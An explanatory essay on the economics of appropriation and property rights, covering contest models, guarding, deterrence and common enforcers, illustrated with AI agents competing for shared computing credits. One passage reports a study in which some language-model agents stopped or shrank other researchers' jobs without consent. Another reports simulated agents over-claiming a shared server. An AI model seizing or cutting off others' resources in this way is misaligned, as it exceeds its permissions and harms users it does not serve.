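# Property rights and institutions that lower the returns to appropriation

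## Why agents spend effort on taking

In economics, appropriation, or taking, is the use of effort to gain control of resources that others hold, claim or could equally use, without producing anything. Examples include theft and rushing to claim open land before a neighbour does. Economists who study appropriation ask how agents divide their effort between producing and taking, how much value they lose in the struggle, and which institutions, such as property rights, lower the return to taking. The agents in their models can be people, families, firms, states or AI agents. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal.

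Suppose two AI agents work for different employees of the same company. Every midnight the company puts 100 computing credits into a shared pool, and neither agent can run a job without credits. An agent can spend its time on its user's work or on trying to get the credits first, for example by checking the pool every second or submitting placeholder jobs to reserve credits it does not need yet. Rushing for the credits adds none to the pool, but an agent that refrains while the other rushes gets no credits and cannot run its user's jobs that day.

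Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) set up a very similar case in *Worse Together*. Their agents acted for 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight budget of tokens (the units used to meter language-model use) that was too small for everyone's jobs. Agents could stop or shrink running jobs, including other people's. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on the Chinese model Qwen did this to their peers without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and its Opus 5 agents never did. Teams of separate Opus 5 agents produced 30% of the best achievable value, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers produced 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

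Those gaps do not measure how much taking lowered the scores. The Opus 5 agents took nothing from each other and still fell far short of the single coordinator, and runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. In the larger teams, most agents never acted. The experiment does show that some current agents take when they can and that others given the same tools do not.

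Agents can harm each other by over-claiming a shared resource, even if none interferes with another's job. In a simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents request computing power from one server with a fixed budget per round. Each agent improves its own service by requesting more, but when their combined requests pass a threshold, the server cuts everyone's allocation.

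A company that owns the pool could rewrite its rules, but not every pool has such an owner. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments of AI agents by the governance that all the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

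Guarding is effort that an owner spends to keep others from taking. It protects output but does not add to it. An effective property right is actual control over a resource and its fruits, whether or not a law recognises it. Grossman argues in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001) that a state and a legal system are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a right. He remarks that even in a modern state, the most important thing most people do to secure their property is probably to lock the door. An agent whose placeholder jobs have tied up 60 credits has an effective property right in those credits, although nobody granted it one.

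### The basic contest

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's share of a prize, or its chance of winning it, from the effort that each side spends. The simplest version makes shares proportional to effort. Let the prize be worth V, let the two agents spend g₁ and g₂ on the contest, and let each unit of effort cost its owner one unit of value. Agent 1 then ends up with

V · g₁/(g₁ + g₂) − g₁

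and agent 2 with the mirror image. Agent 1 gains from more effort as long as the next unit brings in more than the one unit it costs, so it stops where

V · g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1.

Agent 2 stops adding effort where V · g₁/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1. Both agents' conditions can hold only if g₁ and g₂ are equal. Writing g for both gives V/(4g) = 1, so g = V/4.

With 100 credits at stake, each of the two agents spends 25 credits' worth of effort and gets 50 credits, for a net gain of 25. If neither had spent any effort, each would have gained the full 50. The agents have used up half the prize's value by competing for it, a loss economists call rent dissipation.

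Neither agent can do better by changing its spending alone. An agent whose rival spends 25 nets 25 by matching it, but only about 19 by spending 10 and about 22 by spending 40. The two cannot both stay at zero either, because if one spends nothing, the other can take the whole pool with the smallest positive effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, derive the same equilibrium and point out that a credible agreement to share equally would save each side exactly what it now spends on the contest. Such an agreement is hard to make credible because each side does best by breaking it when the other keeps it.

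A larger prize draws proportionally more effort, though it still leaves both sides better off than a smaller one. The waste grows with the number of contestants. With N agents competing for a prize worth V, the same algebra gives each an effort of V(N − 1)/N², so together they waste (N − 1)/N of the prize. That is three quarters with four agents and fifteen sixteenths with sixteen.

The formula can be derived from a simple model of a contest. Suppose the agent with the better performance wins the whole prize, and performance is effort multiplied by luck, with the luck drawn independently for each side from an exponential distribution (many small values, a few large ones). Then agent 1 wins with probability exactly g₁/(g₁ + g₂). Agents who do not mind risk value a 50% chance of 100 credits the same as 50 credits, so they exert the same effort whether the contest splits the prize or awards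 it whole. The formula's empirical support is weaker. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest success function from data on real conflicts. The loss of one half also depends on how strongly a small lead in effort changes the outcome. V/4 is a useful benchmark for seeing the direction of effects, but a poor forecast of what any particular pair of agents will waste.

### A common pool of inputs

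In the basic contest model, each unit of effort lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount, and the prize is something to consume. But an agent wants computing credits to produce something, and time it spends taking them is time it cannot spend using them. Grossman's model includes both of these features.

There are n + 1 identical agents, so that each has n rivals. Each agent has one unit of time and divides it between taking, r, and production, l. The resources start in a common pool, meaning that nobody controls them yet and anyone may appropriate them. The pool holds E units per agent, and each agent gets the fraction of it that matches its fraction of all the time spent on taking. It then combines the resources it obtained, e, with its remaining time to produce

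c = e^α · l^(1−α).

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much resources matter for production relative to time. Output depends almost entirely on having credits when α is near 1, and on working time when α is near 0.

An agent that shifts a little time from production to taking gains on e and loses on l. When all agents behave alike, a 1% increase in an agent's own taking raises its haul by n/(n + 1) of 1%, and this raises its output by α times as much. The loss on the other side is (1 − α) times the percentage fall in its production time. Setting gain equal to loss gives Grossman's result:

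r/l = (n/(n + 1)) · (α/(1 − α)).

For two agents, n is 1. If resources and time matter equally, α = 1/2 and the ratio is 1/2, so each agent spends one hour taking for every two hours producing. A third of all effort goes into taking, but because the agents are identical, each gets the same equal share it would have had if neither had tried to take anything.

The formula gives the following shares of effort spent on taking.

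| Importance of resources (α) | 2 agents | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 43% | 48% |
| 3/4 | 60% | 69% | 74% |

Agents put more effort into taking when they have more rivals, because more of what each agent gains then comes from others. When an agent with half the pool adds effort, it partly dilutes the claim it has already won, whereas an agent with a sixteenth gains almost entirely at others' expense. Grossman sees the same effect in the common remark that life is more competitive in big cities than in small towns. The effect levels off quickly, though. Going from 2 agents to 16 moves the middle row from 33% to 48%, while raising α from 1/2 to 3/4 moves the two-agent figure from 33% to 60%. A higher α makes taking more worthwhile because resources matter more, so each unit taken adds more to output and each hour withdrawn from production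 subtracts less.

Output falls by a smaller share than the share of time agents spend on taking. With two agents and α = 1/2, production is about 18% lower than if the same agents split the pool without a contest. At α = 3/4 they spend 60% of their time on taking, but output falls by only about 20%, because time contributes little to production then.

The split between taking and production does not depend on the size of the pool, E, because doubling the credits doubles both what an hour of taking brings in and the value of an hour of production. In the basic contest, however, doubling the prize doubles the effort. Which model fits depends on what else the agents could do with their time. An agent with other useful work that requires no credits will put more effort into taking when the pool is bigger, while an agent that can do nothing without credits will put in about as much as before.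 Grossman also cites an extension in which scarcity threatens survival, and there a smaller pool makes the taking worse. Adding credits may therefore increase taking, reduce it or leave it about the same.

Grossman's equation does not specify how the taking happens, so it covers a peaceful scramble, a division under threat and an outright fight. It also leaves out agents who already hold claims and can defend them.

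### When the output itself is up for grabs

Credits are an input. If agents can also seize finished work, the incentives get worse, and productive agents suffer most. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two sides that each divide a secure resource between "guns" (any appropriative effort) and "butter" (useful output). The two sides then compete for all the butter, and each gets a share proportional to its guns. If the sides are identical, each puts half its resource into guns.

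If one side is four times as productive as the other, the first would earn 4 and the second 1 under secure property. When all output is contested, the same equations show the less productive side spending twice as much time on guns and collecting two thirds of what remains. Total output falls from 5 to 2.5, of which the productive side gets about 0.8 and the other about 1.7. The productive side gives up four times as much butter for each hour it spends on guns, so it arms less and gets the smaller share. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) conclude more generally that when property is insecure, more productive people can earn less. Their examples are warriors and lords who lived better than the peasants they ruled.

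### Where the idea came from

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo modeled this choice in a few pages of a 1954 book whose subject, according to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, was why some regions of the world are so much poorer than others. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe he was the first to do so for an economy as a whole, but add that the work had no discernible impact, unlike his work in econometrics.

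Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer revisited the problem in 1974 with a model in which agents steal from one another until they reach what Bush and Mayer called a "natural equilibrium". Grossman's common-pool model builds directly on theirs. The proportional formula spread separately, through Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, the competition for privileges that a government grants.

The subject became a field only around 1990, largely through Jack Hirshleifer and Grossman, with Stergios Skaperdas among the early contributors. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer complained that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the standard text of its day. He argued that economics had studied how people make a living through production and exchange, which enlarge the total, but not through predation and conflict,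 which only redistribute it, minus whatever the parties waste in the struggle. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), he asked when agents with no authority above them can settle into a stable balance between producing and fighting.

### What conflict costs

Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as a situation in which the parties choose costly inputs that are "adversarially combined against one another", so that each side's effort cancels some of the other's. In ordinary production, by contrast, inputs work together, as when more labour makes a machine more useful. The definition covers armies, lawyers on opposite sides of a case, and competing athletes. Because athletes also entertain a crowd, the two economists reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests that bring third parties no benefit. The midnight rush for credits is pure conflict, but a contest in which two agents competed for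 a bonus by doing better work would not be.

Skaperdas and Vaidya then compare the cost of conflict with the deadweight costs that economics textbooks cover at length, which are the value lost when a tax or tariff discourages worthwhile work or trade. Estimates of these costs range from 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP for taxes and from 0.01% to 0.2% for trade restrictions. World military spending in 2023 was about 2.3% of world GDP. One study they cite, covering many countries over thirty years, estimated the average welfare cost of conflict at 8% of consumption. Another found that civil wars cost the countries concerned about 20% of GDP over ten years.

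Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that conflict costs far exceed deadweight costs "by any measure", but their comparison does not quite support that. Military spending alone falls within the range for the deadweight cost of taxes, and it is a gross outlay, some of which presumably prevents wars, whereas a deadweight cost is a net loss. The war figures include burnt crops and lost investment as well as effort spent on fighting. In an earlier version of the paper, Skaperdas and Vaidya claimed only that conflict costs are comparable to deadweight losses or exceed them, and their numbers easily support that. Even given this milder claim, it is odd that standard models set the cost of conflict at zero, as they do whenever they treat property rights as perfectly enforced for free.

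The simple models predict too much taking. In every one of them, all agents take all the time. Yet as Grossman observes, most personal possessions and most international borders go unchallenged most of the time. Something makes taking not worth the effort in those cases. The owner's defences might reduce what each unit of taking brings in. A common enforcer, such as a state or a platform operator, might deter attempts by imposing protection or penalties on everyone. Perhaps the agents share by a rule that ignores how hard each one tried to take, or whoever hands out the resource does so in a way that leaves little to gain by rushing. Economists and political theorists have defended each of these explanations, and they disagree about which is correct.

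## The case for owners defending their own claims

On one view, property can be secure without any enforcer. If protecting a claim takes fewer resources than attacking it, owners can guard it so well that would-be takers do better by doing something else. Grossman's everyday example is a locked door. If the lock makes burglary not worth the effort, nobody needs to catch the burglar.

The common-pool model cannot capture this, because nobody in it owns anything yet. Suppose instead that the company from the earlier example stops pooling its credits and gives each of its two agents 50 a day. Each agent can now divide its time between its user's work, protecting its own credits (by locking its running jobs, say) and getting at the other agent's credits. Grossman's second model covers situations like this one. An owner that spends h on guarding, while the other agent spends g on attacking, keeps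 the fraction

p = 1/(1 + θg/h)

of its claim. Here p is the security of the claim, and θ, the effectiveness of taking, measures how much a unit of attack achieves relative to a unit of guarding. If the two sides spend the same amount, the owner keeps two thirds of the claim when θ is 0.5 and ten elevenths when θ is 0.1. Technology affects θ, and so do institutions such as legal ownership or a norm of respecting what others hold. Grossman assumes that θ is below 1. Otherwise an agent might do better by giving its claim away and then attacking it.

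Both agents choose at the same moment. They produce output from credits and working time as in the common-pool model, with α again measuring how much the credits matter. More time on guarding saves more of an agent's own credits, and more time on attacking brings in more of the other's, but both leave less time for using them. Balancing these gains and losses gives

h = g = (α/(1 − α)) · θ/(1 + θ)² · l,

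where l is the time an agent spends producing. Since h and g are equal, p is simply 1/(1 + θ). If credits and time matter equally (α = 1/2), each agent's day looks like this:

| Effectiveness of taking (θ) | Guarding | Attacking | Producing | Share of own claim kept | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 7% | 86% | 91% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 15% | 69% | 67% | 17% |
| just under 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% | 18% |

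In every row, both agents end up with the 50 credits they started with, because each takes as much from the other as it loses. In the bottom row they also waste a third of their time, as two agents did in the common pool. Handing out claims therefore saves effort only to the extent that guarding works better than attacking.

Attacks continue even at θ = 0.1. They must occur when both sides choose at once, because if neither agent expected an attack, neither would guard, and even the slightest attempt would take an unguarded claim. So this model, too, predicts more taking than people usually see. Grossman considers several ways to fix this. A large fixed cost of attacking would prevent attacks, but he doubts that such costs are common enough to explain every secure claim. Agents who deal with each other repeatedly might be able to make credible promises of restraint, but claims also seem secure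 between agents who don't. Of these fixes, only letting the owner guard first requires neither a special cost nor a long relationship.

### Moving first

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, modelled offensive weapons and fortifications separately. The "guns" in the previous section's models served for both attack and defence. Here, weapons can only seize what others have, and fortifications can only protect what one already has. Each side first decides how much to spend on fortifications. Then, after seeing the other's choice, it divides its remaining resources between weapons and production. Grossman and Kim were looking for a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on weapons and every claim is fully secure.

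A simplified example with one owner and one attacker shows why the order of moves matters. In the full model, each side is both owner and attacker. Here, the owner holds a claim worth E = 100 and spends effort h guarding it. The attacker sees h and then chooses its own effort, g. Each side gives up one unit of value for every unit of effort it spends.

The first unit of attack brings in roughly θE/h, and every further unit brings in less. If the owner spends h = θE on guarding, even the first unit only just covers its cost, so the attacker does not begin.

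Whether full deterrence is the owner's best choice depends on θ. If the owner guards less than that, the attacker's best response leaves the owner with the fraction √(h/(θE)) of the claim. The owner's net gain is then E·√(h/(θE)) − h, which rises until h reaches E/(4θ). If θ is at most 1/2, the owner reaches full deterrence by that point, so deterring is best. If θ is higher, the owner stops at E/(4θ) and accepts some loss.

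| Effectiveness of taking (θ) | Guarding | Attack | Share kept | Owner's net gain | Net gain if both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90 | 83 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 75 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 22 | 67% | 33 | 33 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

At θ = 0.25, an owner who moves first spends 25 and the attacker leaves the claim alone. If the two had chosen at the same time, each would have spent 16 and the owner would have kept 80. Moving first therefore takes 9 more units and saves 20. The extra spending is worthwhile only because the attacker sees it and gives up; it would not have been worthwhile against an attacker who had already committed 16. At θ = 1, moving first gives the owner no advantage, since each side spends 25 and the owner loses half the claim whatever the order.

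Grossman adds that the owner's choice of protection has to be irreversible. Once the attacker has turned to other work, the owner would like to stop paying for protection, and an attacker who expected this would wait. A thick wall meets this condition better than a night watchman, who can be sent home.

Guarding that falls short of deterrence can draw more attack than no guarding. With θ = 0.25, an attacker facing guarding of 1 spends 16 and takes most of the claim. Guarding of about 6 raises the attacker's spending to its peak of 25. Above that level of guarding, the attacker spends less, and it stops attacking when guarding reaches 25. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the same pattern in cybersecurity. As the defender invests more, the attacker at first matches the increase, then scales back, and finally stops investing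 once the defender reaches what the paper calls the "Price of Deterrence". Partial guarding can still be worthwhile. Guarding of 12.5 draws more attack than guarding of 1 (about 21 against 16), but it leaves the owner with a net gain of about 58 instead of 19.

### The exact conditions

Grossman and Kim assume that the two sides have the same technology. Azuma (2012), in *領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差*, a Japanese-language paper on territorial disputes, restates their model and extends it to sides with different technology. In the model, two countries each have a territory with resources that they can put into production, fortifications or weapons. Each country wants to end with the largest possible total of output and resources.

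Seizing territory also destroys some of it. Let d be the fraction of the seized resources that the attack destroys, so that the attacker gets only the remaining 1 − d. With identical countries, each one fully deters the other if

2(1 − d)θ ≤ 1.

If 2(1 − d)θ is larger than 1, each country tolerates some attack and keeps the fraction p = 1/(2(1 − d)θ) of its territory. With no destruction, owners deter all attacks when θ ≤ 1/2, as in the illustration. If an attack destroys half of what it seizes, they deter all attacks at any θ up to 1. Destruction makes peace easier to keep because the attacker gains less for the same effort, so less defense is enough to deter it. For the same reason, credits that partly lapse when another agent cancels the job holding them would be easier to protect than credits that transfer intact.

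The condition for a peaceful equilibrium does not depend on the territory's value. If that value doubles, both sides double what they spend on guarding and attacking the territory, and the border stays where it was. A higher value therefore makes a fight more intense but does not turn a peaceful equilibrium into a violent one.

When the owner and the attacker differ in productivity, Azuma finds that θ must be multiplied by the owner's productivity and divided by the attacker's. This is because an attacker who could produce a lot instead of fighting gives up easily, while a more productive owner gives up more output by guarding. The owner can deter an attacker who is twice as productive at any θ up to 1, but can deter one who is half as productive only at θ up to 1/4. Azuma warns that when a country's productivity growth slows sharply, seizing territory becomes more attractive to it relative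 to producing.

Azuma stresses that a single round with two stages is enough for this, so the two sides need not meet again. He also proves that if the same countries make all their choices at once, there is always some attack. The two-stage result fits the fact that nearly every country spends something on defence and few are attacking anyone, though it does not prove that defence is why so few attack.

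### What deterrence costs

Deterrence uses up resources even though no attack occurs. At θ = 0.5 in the illustration, the owner spends 50 to keep a claim worth 100, which is as much as two rivals waste in the basic contest. If the two sides had chosen simultaneously, they would have spent only 44 in total. The owner prefers the more wasteful outcome because it leaves the owner with the whole claim. Grossman and Kim accordingly describe the relation between welfare and the security of claims as complex. When attacks destroy a great deal, however, full deterrence leaves both sides better off.

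The cost is low only where guarding has a large advantage over attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches this conclusion with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small arms burden then keeps the peace. As the advantage shifts towards attack, their welfare falls at first and later recovers somewhat. The simplified illustration follows a similar pattern. Total spending peaks at about 56 when θ is 2/3 and drops to 31 when θ is 2, because an owner facing a very effective attacker mostly gives up.

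Garfinkel and Skaperdas judge that the defender typically has the advantage, but not always. Even with an advantage, θ may not be low enough to make full deterrence worthwhile. Without destruction or productivity differences, full deterrence is worthwhile only if an owner who matches an attacker unit for unit can keep at least two thirds of the claim. I expect a password would meet this condition easily and an open field would not, but the models don't measure either case.

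Fortifications also wear out and become obsolete. *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (Grossman, 2004) lists both processes, along with the advantage of attacking over defending, among the factors that decide whether a territorial settlement holds. An owner who deterred attack last year may have to spend on defense again this year, and a new method of attack can suddenly raise θ.

Some owners are better off tolerating theft. In *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), Grossman and Kim model two dynasties over many generations, one of which may prey on the other. While the potential predator is relatively poor, the richer dynasty tolerates its raids. The raiders' wealth grows relative to that of their victims, whose property becomes less secure, until one generation is better off fortifying it. The property is then safe, but that generation accumulates productive capital more slowly than its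 ancestors did under the raids.

Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, find a similar choice in a society divided into people with much human capital (skills and education) and people with little. The well endowed deter theft when the poorly endowed are numerous and the gap between the groups is modest. If there are few potential thieves, the losses are too small to justify guarding against them. If the gap is wide, honest work pays the poorly endowed so little by comparison that deterring them takes too many resources. Their *Predation and production* (1996) fixes the roles of prey and potential predator in advance, and Carter and Anderton (2001) test that version in the laboratory in *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation*.

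### Artificial agents that learned to hold territory

An early experiment with learning agents produced something like private property without an enforcer. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents collected apples on a map. Apples grew back faster where more uncollected apples were nearby, and never grew back once agents had stripped a patch bare. Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error to collect as many apples as it could for itself. Agents could "tag" one another with a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Tagging earned no apples directly and took time away from collecting.

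In one version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest slowly enough for the apples to keep growing. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more apples than they did. No one had programmed it to hold a territory or conserve apples, but it had a reason to leave apples on the trees because it would be the one to pick them later.

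This experiment supports the stewardship argument for private defence, which holds that an agent that can exclude others has reason to look after what it holds. It gives much less support to the claim that owners can deter attack. The eleven other agents had no beam and could not fight back, so the experiment did not test guarding against a comparable attack. The winning agent also did not start with a claim of its own. It used the same beam to take territory from a common pool and to keep it.

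When all the agents had the beam, they first learned to harvest so fast that they destroyed the stock. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. They then learned to tag one another, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the absence of the tagged agents, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time, so it did not reflect a settled respect for territory.

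On maps with walled regions, a single entrance made it easy to keep others out, and the first agent to learn to do so could take most of the apples for a long time. Perolat and colleagues estimated that each agent did better by tagging, whatever the others did, but average returns were highest when seven agents did not tag. The agents were simple networks that could not negotiate or read rules, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how agents built on language models would act.

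### Thieves who go next door

Critics of private defence object that a lock may protect one house by sending the burglar to another. Imagine ten houses and a burglar who robs one at random each month, taking 100, so that each household expects to lose 10. A lock costs 8 a month and diverts the burglar to any house without one, so each household gains by buying a lock, whatever the others do. But once all ten have locks, the burglar again chooses at random. Each household still expects to lose 10, and together they spend 80 a month on locks that prevent no theft.

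If your neighbours build high walls and you do not, your property becomes the easier target, as Grossman (2002) concedes in a footnote to *Make us a king*. In his model, this effect makes every producer spend more on guarding for any given number of predators. *Private enforcement and social efficiency* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2005) shows how protection bought by rich owners deflects predators towards properties of lower value, whose owners may be least able to buy protection themselves.

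Defenders of private guarding can reply that the burglar in this example has no other occupation. If locks make burglary worse than honest work, some burglars quit, and then each lock protects the neighbours as well as its owner. Grossman includes this effect in his main argument and mentions high walls only in the footnote. People in his model choose between producing and preying on producers, and guarding lowers the return to preying. But no single producer can noticeably change how many others become predators, so each ignores that benefit and guards too little. The parameter θ here scales the number of predators per producer. When θ is 0.25, a fifth of the population lives by predation, producers spend a fifth of their resources on guarding, and everyone consumes 64% of what they could without predators.

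Private guarding therefore has one side effect that leads to too much of it and another that leads to too little. De Meza and Gould (1992), in *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights*, show that even in a perfectly competitive economy, owners acting separately may enforce their rights more or less than is efficient. The economy may also have several stable outcomes and settle in one that only a large change would improve. We cannot tell from theory alone which error is more likely, because it depends on whether thieves who meet a good lock mostly move on to other targets or mostly give up.

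The case for owners defending their own claims is weaker when there are many owners. Guarding first works so well in the two-sided model because a single owner facing a single attacker gets the whole benefit of deterrence. With many owners, much of that benefit goes to the neighbours. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, Grossman and Kim avoid this problem by assuming that the well-endowed owners decide together how much each of them will guard, before anyone chooses between producing and preying. They do not explain what holds the owners to that decision, even though each would save by leaving the guarding to the others.

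## The case for a common enforcer

Owners who agree on how much each will guard need something to enforce the agreement. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", only a power they all fear can enforce it.

Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Anyone who plants or builds must therefore expect others to come and take the results, and the safest response is to strike first. Hobbes's owner moves first by subduing the neighbours, whereas the owner who moves first in Grossman and Kim's model builds fortifications. People who would have been content with what they had must then also subdue others or be overrun. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, because everyone has to live as if an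 attack were coming. Nobody farms or builds much, because "the fruit thereof is uncertain".

Hobbes argues that small alliances do not solve the problem, because a few extra fighters on the other side can defeat them. A large crowd also fails if its members follow their own judgement, since they will disagree about how to use their strength. He therefore wants everyone to hand the right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. He knows that people lock their doors even where there are laws and armed officers, and takes this as a sign of what they think of their neighbours. Grossman takes it as a sign that owners secure their own property.

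Grossman's *Make us a king* offers a way to work out how much a common power is worth, which Hobbes did not try to do.

### Producers and predators

The title comes from the biblical story where the Israelites ask for a king to "judge us", although the prophet Samuel warns them that a king will tax them for his own purposes. Grossman asks whether theft alone gives people enough reason to accept such a ruler.

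In his model, a large number of identical people each have X units of resources. Each person chooses to be a producer or a predator, who makes nothing and lives on what producers make. R is the number of predators per producer. G is the amount a producer spends on guarding for each unit spent on production, so G = 1 means an even split. A producer makes X/(1 + G) and keeps the fraction

p = 1/(1 + θR/G).

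More predators lower p, and more guarding raises it. As before, θ measures how effective taking is, but here it can exceed 1.

A producer's consumption is the fraction kept times the amount made:

C = p · X/(1 + G) = X · G/((G + θR)(1 + G)).

Guarding more means keeping a larger fraction of a smaller output. Each producer treats the number of predators as given. The best choice is where the proportional gain from a little more guarding equals the proportional loss of output:

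θR/(G(G + θR)) = 1/(1 + G).

This simplifies to G² = θR, so each producer chooses G = √(θR). If there are four times as many predators, producers double their guarding ratio.

The predators share what the producers lose. With R predators per producer, each predator gets

D = ((1 − p)/R) · X/(1 + G).

Dividing this by the producer's consumption gives D/C = θ/G. The two occupations yield the same consumption only when G = θ. If G is below θ, preying yields more than producing, so more people turn to it. If G is above θ, nobody wants to prey.

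Producers choose G = θ only if √(θR) = θ, so R = G = θ in equilibrium. Producers keep 1/(1 + θ) of what they make, and every predator and producer consumes X/(1 + θ)².

With θ = 1, half the people produce and half prey on them. Each producer spends half of X on guarding, makes 0.5X with the rest and loses half of that to a predator. Everyone ends up with 0.25X, and total output is a quarter of what it could be. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, gets the same figures from a simpler formula in which a producer who spends a fraction x of the day on guarding keeps a fraction x of the output.

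### A faithful enforcer

If there is an enforcer that acts only in the producers' interest and can compel each of them to guard slightly more than θ, preying yields less than producing, so everybody produces. Nobody loses anything to predators, and each person consumes about X/(1 + θ). With θ = 1, that is 0.5X, twice as much as without the enforcer.

The enforcer achieves this with almost no extra guarding per producer. At θ = 1, producers were already using half their resources for guarding. The gain comes from the half of the population that stops preying on others and starts producing.

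No producer could achieve this alone, and producers who achieved it together could not sustain it voluntarily. Once the predators have gone, R is zero, so each producer's best choice of guarding, √(θR), is also zero. If everyone acts on that, preying becomes very attractive and the predators return. Grossman calls deterrence a non-excludable public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it. People provide too little of such a good when each decides alone how much to contribute.

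| Effectiveness of taking (θ) | People who prey without an enforcer | Consumption without an enforcer | Consumption with a faithful enforcer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.83X | 0.91X | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.64X | 0.80X | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.44X | 0.67X | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25X | 0.50X | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.06X | 0.25X | 4 |

The ratio in the last column, 1 + θ, is Grossman's measure of the advantage of choosing collectively. It grows with θ because, without an enforcer, more people turn to predation when taking is more effective. The gain in consumption, however, peaks at 0.25X when θ = 1 and then shrinks, because at high θ so many resources go into guarding that even a society without predators is poor.

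At θ = 3, people under a faithful enforcer spend three quarters of their resources guarding against predators. They must keep doing so even when there are no predators, because guarding is what deters predation. This kind of common enforcer therefore eliminates the waste from taking but almost none of the waste from guarding. Duffy and Kim later tested the model's predictions with people in a laboratory.

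A common enforcer can also help where locks only push thieves next door and owners buy too many of them. The burglar and the locks together cost the ten households 180 a month, so a patrol that stopped the burglar altogether would be worth any price below that. But the enforcer has to know that the locks only displace theft, since compelling the households to buy better ones would add to the waste. Anderson and Bandiera find that the availability of private protection may limit what even a benevolent state can do, because the protection that some owners buy harms poorer ones.

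### Protection that covers many owners

Grossman deliberately leaves out another advantage of guarding together, that some kinds of protection work better when shared. One lookout can warn a whole village. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) model this in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* by adding private and collective protection together. A producer who spends x on private protection, in a group whose members contribute an average of z each to collective protection, keeps the fraction p(x + f(z)) of the output. Because f(z) is larger than z, each producer is better protected when everyone contributes a unit than when each spends it alone.

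Each member of a group of k producers gives up all of what they contribute but gets only 1/k of the benefit, which weakens the incentive to contribute. To see how much this matters in a simple case, let p(x) = x, as in Skaperdas's example, and f(z) = √z.

| Arrangement | Contribution to common protection | Private guarding | Share of output kept | Producer's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
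| Voluntary, group of 16 | 0.1% | 48% | 52% | 0.27 |
| Voluntary, group of 4 | 1.6% | 43% | 55% | 0.31 |
| Voluntary, group of 2 | 6% | 34% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Best contributions, enforced | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0.39 |

Voluntary groups do better than isolated producers, but they lose most of that advantage by the time they reach 16 members. An enforcer that can make everyone contribute the best amount restores the advantage at any group size.

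Producers might instead hire guards and pay them by contract. Skaperdas objects that this assumes contracts can already be enforced. A customer of a security firm in a modern state does not fear extortion by the firm's staff, because the customer can sue. Without courts, only social norms could stop hired guards from demanding more than the bandits did. A market for protection therefore needs an enforcer. The same objection applies to any enforcer that nobody else can hold to its word, including the self-interested ruler Samuel warned about.

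### Adding to the owner's own guarding

A faithful enforcer in the producer-predator model makes owners guard more. An institution can also supply protection itself, so that owners need to guard less. In *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, Grossman represents this with a term ρ, which he adds to the owner's own guarding:

p = 1/(1 + θg/(h + ρ)).

As in the two-agent model, h is the owner's guarding and g is the attacker's effort. The idea draws on *Extortion* by Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), a study of gangs that extort money from shops.

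In the earlier example, one owner with a claim worth E = 100 faces one attacker. The attacker's first unit of effort now brings in about θE/(h + ρ), where h is the owner's protection and ρ is the platform's, so an attack is not worthwhile once h + ρ reaches θE. With θ = 0.25, deterring the attack takes 25 units of protection in total. If the platform supplies 10, the owner adds 15 and keeps 85 after subtracting that effort. If the platform supplies all 25, the owner doesn't need to guard the claim.

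This also removes the need to move first, because ρ protects the claim even when the owner does nothing. If ρ is at least θE, the attacker has no reason to attack, whoever moves first.

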